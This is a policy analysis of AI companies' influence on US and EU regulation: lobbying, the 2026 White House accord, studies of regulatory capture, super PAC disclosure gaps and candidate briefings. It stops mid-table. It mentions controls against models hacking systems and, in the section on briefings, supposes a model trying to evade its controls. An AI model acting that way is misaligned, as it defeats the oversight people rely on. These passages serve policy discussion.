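OpenAI's endorsement does not show that the company shaped the law. A company may endorse a bill because legislators accepted its amendments, or because the bill is going to pass and opposing it would look bad. OpenAI also had a possible motive of its own, which was to promote its plan for matching state laws. Telling these reasons apart would require comparing the company's written comments with successive versions of the bill. The Illinois case does show that a legislature could pass stricter rules than California's while the industry was spending heavily on politics. But until the audits start, companies can still lobby over who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit has to cover.

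### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

European lawmakers faced similar lobbying earlier. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by what people used it for, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. In 2022, governments considered extending those duties to general-purpose models. That year OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main model, was not in itself a high-risk system, Time reported in 2023. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that used a model for risky purposes.

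The final act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It gave them a separate set of duties, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI got the classification it wanted but also faced duties that were not in the original proposal. The most likely reason for these added duties is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which lawmakers could see that a general-purpose model did not fit a law organised by use. That poor fit also makes OpenAI's argument about classification look less self-serving.

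In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Two European AI start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The final act kept binding duties but exempted many open-source models from some of them. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for a broad open-source exemption and a higher computing threshold. The three governments had their own economic reasons for wanting national champions, so the companies were probably encouraging a policy the governments already liked.

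The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the experts.

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The final code named only four risks that every signatory had to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The shorter list benefited developers, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on the most severe harms. Companies disliked outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but the final code kept it, with exceptions. Meta refused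 to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that it did not control the drafting, but it is not evidence of how much the other developers obtained.

### Companies on opposite sides

The developers disagreed about most of these rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Leaned in favour after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
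| Ten-year ban on state enforcement, 2025 | Opposed | Wanted preemption in exchange for voluntary cooperation | Lobbied for it, according to the Financial Times | Lobbied for it, according to the Financial Times |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed, with reservations |

Almost any outcome pleases some developers and disappoints others, so it is hard to say that "the industry" captured AI policy. Developers' disagreements also make influence easier to detect, because when Anthropic and Meta ask for opposite things, the result shows which company came closer to getting what it wanted. For example, the 2025 ban failed despite support from four of the world's largest companies.

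Disagreement among companies does not rule out capture. One faction can win, or rivals can disagree in public about a bill while all opposing a stronger measure that legislators never consider. In economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules. The state laws fit that objection reasonably well, since New York's $500 million revenue threshold exempts most newcomers. There is a separate dispute over whether Anthropic's support for safety rules is an attempt at capture.

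### The White House accord of September 2026

In one case a company certainly affected the wording, because its chief executive wrote the draft. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The executives were Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

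*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounted that Zuckerberg had been sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

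The text fits on one page and asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino set out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
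- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Stan noted that the accord contains no penalties or timetable, and Mascellino reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a consumer-protection claim for breaking a public promise. But the accord itself gives nobody the power to enforce it, whereas Illinois's audits are required by law.

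People who make a voluntary pledge normally write it themselves, so the harder question is whether the pledge replaced a binding rule. In August the White House had been considering a national AI regulator, and Zuckerberg raised concerns about it in a phone call with Trump. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two models then under discussion, one resembling FINRA, which brokerage firms fund to supervise themselves, and the other resembling the film industry's voluntary age ratings. Constantin saw the call as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the government.

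The call is weaker evidence than that suggests. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump called Zuckerberg, whereas Constantin's headline describes Zuckerberg calling Trump. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to abandon the plan. That account came from a White House official, who had a reason to make the president look independent. The June executive order does not fit the pattern well either, because its earlier draft was also voluntary.

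A request about who is appointed to a regulator can matter as much as a request to change a rule's text. If the regulator's members do not want to use its powers, those powers have no practical effect, but a comparison of drafts would show no change.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump has long disliked AI regulation and could have responded the same way without Zuckerberg. The accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and its signatories expected different things from it. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress later writes the four layers into law, Zuckerberg will have set the agenda for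 a federal statute, and the lack of deadlines in his draft will matter more.

### Research on capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, before the companies moved into elections, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways that companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

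| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, meaning officials' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. A majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory predicts strict rules that shut out competitors. The experts agreed much less about what good rules would achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but they named 14 goals in all, including innovation, fairness and legal certainty.

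The counts show which channels experts noticed, not how often a channel changed a rule, and the table of options may have prompted some answers. The experts also spoke before Congress voted on preemption and before any of the three main state laws passed, so their view that capture had not happened does not cover the period since.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reached a much more alarming conclusion. They catalogued 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and to evade existing law, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The catalogue is good evidence that companies try to influence governments in many ways. But these attempts can fail, and breaking copyright law doesn't change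 it. To count as capture under the narrower definition, each of the 249 instances would still have to be linked to a rule that turned out worse for the public.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines public comments to federal agencies, a channel of influence that leaves a full written record. Agencies must usually invite comments before they issue a rule, and they often do so before issuing guidance or reports. The researchers gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited.

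The study tested a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control by supplying more technical material than regulators can assess for themselves. It found little support for this in the comments. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A small cluster of organisations made more than half of all self-citations.

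These results do not show that businesses have little influence, because a company with direct access to the president may not put its best arguments in a public comment. The researchers also left out proposals that never led to a government response, so the results miss any case where companies persuaded an agency to do nothing.

### What comparing submissions with rules can prove

Tran and colleagues measured what reached the agencies but not how the agencies used it. Research on other kinds of regulation has found mixed evidence that comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Large computational studies have found weak links at best between what commenters request and what the rules contain. Tran and colleagues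 also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to defend the rule in court, so a company's name in the explanation of a rule doesn't prove that the company got what it requested.

A researcher could do the same for the RAISE Act by listing every change that companies, trade groups and safety organisations requested, and checking each against the December version. If most of the successful requests came from companies, that would show the final law was closer to their wishes than the original bill, but not that they caused the difference, because Hochul may have wanted the same things. Emails released under public-records law, or a sponsor's explanation like Wiener's, could show whether they did. The comparison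 would also miss anything companies achieved before the first draft, when agenda-setting matters most, and it would not settle whether a $1 million fine is too small.

Studying only the best-known cases may also understate company influence. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and most get little attention. The best-known disputes are those where companies met organised opposition. Companies may have more success changing an obscure definition that nobody else is watching.

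Company influence is easiest to detect when companies ask for conflicting things. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all asked the White House to make it easier to supply data centres with power, and in July the administration promised to do so in its AI Action Plan. Trump already wanted faster energy permits, so this is weak evidence that the companies influenced the plan. On chip exports, however, Anthropic wanted tighter controls while Nvidia wanted to sell more to China. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government would allow them again. The administration reversed its decision soon after the meeting and against Anthropic's request, which suggests that Nvidia influenced it. But the administration was also negotiating with China over rare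 earth minerals, and officials described the chip sales as part of that deal.

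## What the public can see, and proposals to change it

Showing that a company changed a rule usually takes evidence of who met whom and what they asked for, and very little of that appears in public filings. US disclosure law mostly covers money. Anyone can look up the date and amount of a $3,500 gift from AnthroPAC to a member of Congress, but not whether Anthropic's chief executive spent an hour with that member.

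### What each activity leaves on the record

| Activity | Who receives the report | How soon | What the public sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Congress | 20 days after each quarter | Issues and bills, chambers and agencies contacted, lobbyists' names, total spending | The company's position and the people it met |
| Company PAC gifts | FEC | Monthly, or quarterly in an election year | Each gift to a candidate; donors of more than $200 a year | Why the PAC chose those candidates |
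| Super PAC money | FEC | As for company PACs; large ad purchases within 24 or 48 hours | Donors of more than $200 a year; candidates the ads support or oppose | Anyone behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit |
| 501(c)(4) money | FEC for election ads; the tax authorities for an annual return | 24 or 48 hours for large ad purchases; up to ten and a half months after the year ends for the return | Election ads, total income, grants to other groups | Most donors |
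| Candidate briefings | Usually nobody, since lobbying law covers officials and not candidates | – | Nothing | That the briefing happened |
| Executives' meetings with officials | Congress, as part of the lobbying total | 20 days after each quarter | The company's total spending | The date, the people present and the request |
| Grassroots organising | Nobody at federal level in most cases; some states, including New York | Varies by state | Little, unless a state requires more | Who organised the calls and letters, and at what cost |

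A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, a threshold every large developer easily exceeds. The reports it files list the bills it lobbied on but not the positions it took. A company that wanted Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years could have described its work in the same words as a company that opposed the ban.

Executives' meetings are even harder to trace. No federal law requires the White House to publish its visitor logs or members of Congress to publish their calendars. The public learned of Zuckerberg's August call with Trump because an official described it to reporters.

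### Donors behind nonprofits

The largest gap in the money records is at 501(c)(4) groups. By the eve of the midterms, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC, according to the FEC filings that Koltai examined. The super PACs' filings list Public First Action as the source of this $24.3 million, which paid for election work, but they don't show who gave Public First Action the money. The public does know who gave the $40 million that may not pay for election work.

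Leading the Future's side has the same gap. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. The news site NOTUS found that Leading the Future had given the group $5 million, which appears in Leading the Future's filings because a super PAC has to report what it gives away. Build American AI doesn't have to disclose where the rest of its money came from.

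The annual tax returns will not help much. A group's return for 2026 is due in May 2027, and an extension can delay it until November, a year after the election. The public version leaves out donors' names, and since 2020 most of these groups have not had to report them to the tax authorities either.

Super PACs must name their donors, but sometimes only after the vote. Before New York's primary on 23 June, a super PAC that reported quarterly had to disclose money it received up to 3 June. One that took its first cheque on 4 June could legally have advertised until primary day without naming the donor until mid-July. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes how Lead Left PAC, which has no known connection to AI, used this kind of timing and spent more than $2.4 million in Democratic primaries. The two AI networks started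 early enough for voters to learn about their largest super PAC donors, but any money their super PACs received after 14 October stayed private until 3 December.

### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

The trail can also disappear where the money is spent, as Leading the Future shows. The super PAC's filings name its donors, but the amounts are easy to misread. In a complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) put its funding at more than $125 million: $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, and $25 million from the Brockmans. Koltai also reported a total of $125 million. The true total was probably closer to $75 million, because FEC rules attribute a partnership's gift to both the firm and its partners, so the same $50 million can appear twice. Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million. If it had raised $125 million,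 it should have had more than $70 million left, but the whole network reported $34 million in cash.

Most of what it paid out went to Think Big and American Mission, its Democratic and Republican arms. Each arm then paid nearly everything it spent to a single new company, and the public cannot see where the money went from there. By the time of the May 2026 complaint, Think Big had paid about $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94.4%, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

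Both recipients are limited liability companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, and both gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no client outside the network. Summit Ridge's one other known customer was a Florida PAC, funded entirely by Leading the Future, that supported Byron Donalds for governor. Yet the two companies had supposedly supplied polling, research, television and online ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, services that campaigns normally buy from different specialists.

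The sums grew quickly, and by late October American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. These payments total $38.7 million, so The Intercept's headline figure of "more than $30 million" was, if anything, conservative.

Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. The committee often does not have to name the subcontractors its main contractor hires. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it need not list the firms its media consultant hired. The consultant was a separate business, negotiated with the campaign at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge do not meet those conditions, so the super PACs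 must name the firms that did the work.

The FEC has acted on hidden payments before. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, used his media consultant to pay a phone-bank firm linked to the white supremacist David Duke, and admitted that he did so to keep the firm's name out of his reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a contractor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. Both cases were easier than this one because investigators could identify the person or firm whose name was missing. The evidence against the AI super PACs is circumstantial. It strongly suggests that something unusual was going on, but it does not show whom Lantern and Summit Ridge paid or whether they had staff of their own.

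Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions, but had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. An earlier dispute suggests how it might argue this. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC v. FEC* recounts the group's 2020 complaint that Donald Trump's re-election campaign had hidden payments behind two firms. Three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss the case, reasoning that a committee has to report whom its contractor pays only if the contractor is merely a conduit. Trump's lawyers had argued that campaigns rarely need to itemise the "ultimate payees", according to Associated Press' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*. By the commissioners' reasoning, the super PACs might win by showing that Lantern and Summit Ridge really managed the work. The firms' invoices and payrolls would probably show whether they did.

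The complaint is about who received the money, not who gave it. Some advertising firms work for both a candidate and an outside group, and can carry campaign plans from one to the other. A list of payees is one of the few ways outsiders can spot this. Campaign Legal Center did not accuse the network of coordination. It suggested that the firms wanted to avoid criticism for opposing AI rules or for helping a network that supports both parties.

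### The FEC in 2026

The FEC could not act on the complaint because it had lacked a quorum since the end of April 2025. The law stays in force without a quorum, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. Prosecutors have to prove that someone broke the law knowingly and wilfully, so they are unlikely to take up a dispute over how much a super PAC must disclose about its contractors.

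Shana Broussard, one of the FEC's two remaining commissioners, appealed to the Senate in April. "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four," she wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026). Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December and that their confirmation looked likely.

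A restored quorum would not guarantee an investigation, since the two Democrats and two Republicans would all have to agree to one. The commission is also losing experienced staff, and it estimated that those who left in the 2026 fiscal year had about 229 years of institutional knowledge between them. The five-year limit on the first disputed reports runs until early 2031, so the commission still has time to act. Campaign finance law lets a complainant sue the FEC if it has not acted within 120 days, but a court would normally give the agency a chance to act before letting the complainant sue the super PACs directly.

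### What *NRSC v. FEC* means for reform

In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on coordinated party spending, overruling a 2001 decision that had upheld them partly as a way to curb donors' "undue influence". The majority said the government may limit campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of it. It also said that the limits on gifts to candidates, the rule on earmarked gifts and disclosure already stop donors from using a party to get around the candidate limits, as the FEC explained.

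Critics doubt that these safeguards are enough. Campaign Legal Center's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Key Campaign Finance Provision* described the 6–3 ruling as turning parties into "conduits for huge contributions to benefit individual candidates". The majority relied on disclosure, but while the FEC could publish parties' reports that summer, it could not penalise anyone for a false one. The ruling makes new limits on political money harder for reformers to defend in court and leaves new disclosure rules comparatively safe.

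### Voluntary disclosure

Companies can publish more than the law requires. Under the model code of conduct from the Center for Political Accountability, a company discloses its election-related spending from company funds, including payments that trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups may use for politics, and its directors review the spending. The group's annual index, produced with the Zicklin Center at the Wharton School, scores large listed companies on their disclosure, policies and oversight.

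The index scores companies on openness, not restraint, so a company can spend heavily and still score well. It also leaves out lobbying and candidate briefings. It covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta because they are publicly traded, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, which are private. For those two, outsiders have to compare what each company has promised with what it has published.

Anthropic has committed to disclose its political gifts and make them under written criteria. It has a fair record on disclosure, having announced both gifts to Public First Action when the law did not require it to. But its October job posting did not set out the criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether a gift meets them.

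OpenAI has promised less. It said in a June statement that if its approach to political giving changed, "we will be transparent about it", but it did not say how soon or in how much detail. In the same statement, it asked advocacy groups to "be honest about whom they represent". OpenAI could apply that standard to itself by publishing any payment to the American Infrastructure Alliance, the data centre group it reportedly backs.

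An AI company that listed on the stock market would have to tell investors about material risks, which could include a dispute with a regulator, but no securities rule requires a list of political gifts. Since late 2015 Congress has used spending laws to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from writing such a rule. Shareholders can propose a vote on disclosure, and many companies have published more in response to such proposals. This may be getting harder, since the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned in 2025 whether companies had to put non-binding proposals to a vote. Proposals also work poorly where a founder controls the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

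### Campaign Legal Center's proposals

In its September report, Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. It called for stronger disclosure, stricter enforcement of coordination rules, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

Disclosure is the most achievable of these proposals. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* similarly calls for political advertisers to name their donors before Election Day. The main free-speech objection is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2021, when it struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, though it has been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules for elections. The practical objection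 is that a donor can give through a second nonprofit, so the public learns only that group's name. Arizona voters addressed this in 2022 by requiring groups that spend heavily on state campaigns to trace large gifts to their original source. A similar federal rule could reveal the original sources of Public First Action's $24.3 million.

Tighter coordination rules would make it harder for a super PAC to operate as part of a campaign. But rules that were too broad might lead a policy group to stop talking to candidates for fear of making its later ads illegal. Candidates can also post their preferred messages on their websites for outside groups to copy, without speaking to anyone.

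Ending unlimited spending would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the country to amend the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Neither looks likely soon. Opponents of limits argue that a government could use the power to limit election spending against its critics, including nonprofits and film-makers. A limit would also restrain groups that want stronger AI rules, as well as those that want weaker ones.

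### Pledges to refuse AI money

Candidates can pledge to turn down AI money without a new law. A pledge may even help them, since about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had an AI super PAC's backing. But Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, paid for that poll. The networks' ads also seldom mention AI, so many voters would never learn of the connection.

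A candidate can return a PAC's cheque but cannot stop a super PAC from buying ads. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown discouraged outside ads by each agreeing to give half the cost of any that helped them to a charity of the other's choice. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air. The arrangement depended on both candidates signing. In a race like Bores's, a candidate who signed alone would give up outside support while outside groups continued their attacks.

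Pledges also need to define AI money. A pledge that covered only company PACs would have let Bores accept $263,000 from Anthropic's employees. One that covered every employee would turn away engineers who give because they want stricter rules for their own employers. Candidates have the right to refuse any donation, but a broad pledge would discourage some of the people who know most about the technology from taking part in politics.

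### State limits on corporate spending

Some states have tried to restrict election spending directly. In 2024 Maine voters capped gifts to super PACs in state races at $5,000, but a federal judge blocked the law in 2025. In Montana, campaigners proposed changing corporation law so that the state would no longer grant companies the power to spend on elections. They argue that a company has only the powers a state gives it. Opponents reply that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by redefining a corporation. The Supreme Court struck down Montana's earlier ban on corporate election spending in 2012.

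Montana's approach would cover Meta's super PACs, which the company funds, but not a personal gift from someone like Brockman, while Maine's cap would cover both. A state that restricted only corporations could therefore shift influence from companies to their richest executives and investors, whose gifts are harder to attribute to a company.

### The EU transparency register

The European Union discloses less about money but more about meetings. In a joint public register, organisations that lobby its institutions list their clients or interests, the laws they track, their staff numbers and their yearly spending, usually as a range. Senior European Commission officials may generally meet only registered lobbyists, and must publish who attended, when and what the subject was. Members of the European Parliament must publish such meetings too. Under similar rules in Washington, Amodei's meeting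 with Wiles and Bessent in April 2026 would have appeared on an official list, whether or not a reporter found out about it. But companies report their own figures to the EU register, the usual penalty for false ones is removal, and the register covers little of companies' lobbying of national governments. When Mistral and Aleph Alpha pressed Paris and Berlin to weaken the AI Act, much of that work fell outside it.

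## Education or influence: the arguments tested

Anthropic describes its planned program for candidates as education, while critics such as Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability see an attempt to shape regulation. Each view rests on several claims, some much stronger than others. Even from a complete register of meetings, the public could not tell whether a candidate left a meeting better informed or merely friendlier to the company.

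### The case for education

The argument that briefings educate runs as follows:

1. Many officials and candidates lack the technical knowledge to judge AI rules.
2. Developers hold facts about their models that nobody else has.
3. The company offers its briefings to both parties alike.
4. Politicians who attend therefore make better decisions.

One objection to the claim about technical knowledge is that politicians can learn from other sources. Members of Congress can ask the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office, and anyone can call a university. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that legislators usually have enough information but lack the time and staff to use it. Many AI disputes are also about values, such as who should pay when a chatbot gives harmful advice. But the two congressional agencies don't work for governors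 or first-time candidates, and AI changes quickly. Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from struggling with a single line of working code to writing most of the software at the leading developers. The claim therefore holds better for a new candidate with one technology adviser than for a senator whose committee has expert staff.

Developers hold facts that outsiders lack, such as test results for unreleased models. But this supports compulsory reporting at least as much as private briefings. If only Anthropic knows that a model tried to evade its controls, the public gains more from a law that makes the company report it than from a meeting where the company may choose to mention it. The facts that only a developer has are also the ones it has most commercial reason to withhold. Defenders of private briefings can fairly reply that reporting laws are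 new and narrow, while a company can brief a candidate this month. But a first briefing would probably cover how language models work and what regulators have tried so far, which a good lecturer could explain.

Briefings offered to both parties can still be one-sided, because the parties are not the only sides in the debate. Anthropic could give a Republican and a Democrat the same talk, and both would hear its case for rules on testing without hearing anyone's case for a pause or for leaving developers alone. Equal treatment does make it harder for a company to trade help for one party's goodwill. It also discourages a company from calling the danger grave to one party and manageable to the other, since someone might compare the slides.

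The weakest part of the argument is the claim that briefings improve decisions. Accurate facts can make a decision worse if they all favour one side. Defenders of briefings can reply that the realistic alternative is often no briefing at all, and that an interested party may be right. When OpenAI objected in 2022 to the EU's plans for general-purpose models, for example, it protected its business but also identified a real problem with the law. Nobody seems to have compared politicians who attended AI briefings with similar ones who did not, and such a study would first need an agreed measure of a good decision.

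### The case for influence

The opposing argument has five steps:

1. The company has a stake in what the politician decides.
2. It chooses which facts and options to present.
3. The politician cannot easily check them.
4. The people who run the briefings also manage political money.
5. Decisions therefore tilt towards the company.

Both sides accept that AI companies have a financial stake in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while it asked for regulation. Defenders answer that everyone who briefs politicians wants something, including safety nonprofits that need donors and professors who need grants, and that having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false. Critics reply that the companies have far greater resources. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's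 money drowns out ordinary people, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Data centres are a poor example, though, because voters sided against them in nearly every ballot measure in November. The worry fits technical rules better, since few voters follow debates about them.

A briefing can be accurate and still omit copyright, electricity prices or the option of pausing AI development. Rivals and critics could fill the gaps, but only if they know the briefing took place, and no federal law requires anyone to tell them. Even if they find out, a small campaign may not have time to meet with them too.

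Hall and Deardorff give the best reasons to trust what lobbyists say. Lobbyists deal with the same offices for years, most groups' aims are no secret, and a lie can ruin a career. These pressures discourage false statements more than omissions, and they take longer to work on forecasts. If a company tells a candidate in 2027 that a rule would make the United States lose its lead over China, or that models will soon help amateurs build biological weapons, the candidate has to take a position before anyone can check the prediction.

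### Whether donors get a better hearing

The claim about money starts from the design of Anthropic's program, in which the employee who briefs candidates also recommends which of them the company PAC should support. Defenders can point out that the PAC's gifts are too small to buy a legislator's vote. Hall and Deardorff cite a study of farm PACs whose figures imply that an extra $180 bought a vote during debate on the 1985 farm bill, and they find that price hard to believe. But even a small gift might help a company get a politician's attention.

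*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested this in an experiment with congressional offices. The liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked House members of one party to meet local CREDO members who had donated to campaigns, to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts, then randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email calling the visitors donors. The other two received an email that called them constituents but was otherwise the same.

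| Who the office made available | Offices told of donors (64) | Offices told of constituents (127) |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| The member or any senior staff | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The donor label got CREDO meetings with more senior people, but not more meetings overall. The counts in the top row are small, 8 offices against 3, though a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the label made no difference. The evidence is weaker for members of Congress alone. The emails did not say that the visitors had given to the member they were asking to meet, so offices may have been hoping for future gifts, or may have taken "donor" as a sign of a serious group.

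The experiment showed little about whether better meetings change laws, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, and the share who did was the same in both groups.

Little of this applies to Amodei or Altman, who can already meet a White House chief of staff or a Speaker of the House. It matters more for their less senior employees, and for small safety groups that have no donors to mention. Candidates may respond more strongly than House members did, since many need the money more, but that is a guess. The most relevant detail for Anthropic is that the visitors only had to be known as donors and did not have to offer anything. A candidate who knows that the briefer also helps choose the PAC's recipients has much the same information as those 64 offices, even if nobody mentions money.

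### What companies pay lobbyists for

If lobbying were mainly education, companies should pay most for people who know a subject well. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tests this using the records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It counts lobbyists as specialists if their work was concentrated on a few issues, and as connected to a politician if they had personally donated to that politician's campaign. It then compares what clients paid outside firms for otherwise similar work.

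Having a relevant specialist on the team raised the price by about 3% to 5%. A relevant connection raised it by 8% to 10%, or roughly $5,000 to $6,300 on an average lobbying report of $63,200. Teams made up only of former White House staff cost about 20% more. Lobbyists also tended to change subject, for example from health care to defence, when a politician they had supported moved to a new committee. Those who did so were probably not selling deep knowledge of a subject.

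Politicians still seem more willing to deal with a lobbyist from the other party if that lobbyist knows the subject. About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the other party, compared with 17% of the generalists. This is encouraging for a company that wants to brief both parties while its leaders mostly support one. However, these cross-party specialists made up under 8% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while generalists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

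The findings may understate the value of expertise in AI. Fees reflect scarcity, and many people in Washington understood tax or defence in 2005. Few people outside the developers know what an unreleased AI model can do. The data also cover outside firms, whereas Anthropic plans to use its own staff. But the most senior political hires fit the older pattern fairly well. Chris Lehane brought OpenAI mainly political experience, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar brought Anthropic government connections as well as knowledge of AI rules.

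Bertrand and colleagues also draw on a theory of how to learn from biased advisers. A politician who hears from only one adviser has to guess how much that adviser is exaggerating. If two advisers want opposite things, each can exaggerate less without being exposed by the other. A candidate would probably learn more from one session with both Anthropic and Meta than from two sessions with either company alone.

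### Help for politicians who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give research, political information and labour to legislators who share their goals but lack the time to pursue them. This help lets legislators do more to advance those goals without changing their preferences.

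An invented example shows how the subsidy works. An office has 100 staff hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI.

| What the company offers | Hours of work on AI | Hours of work on other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 |
| Ten hours of help, with no effort needed from the office | 22 | 88 |
| An hour of help for every hour the office spends on AI | 40 | 80 |
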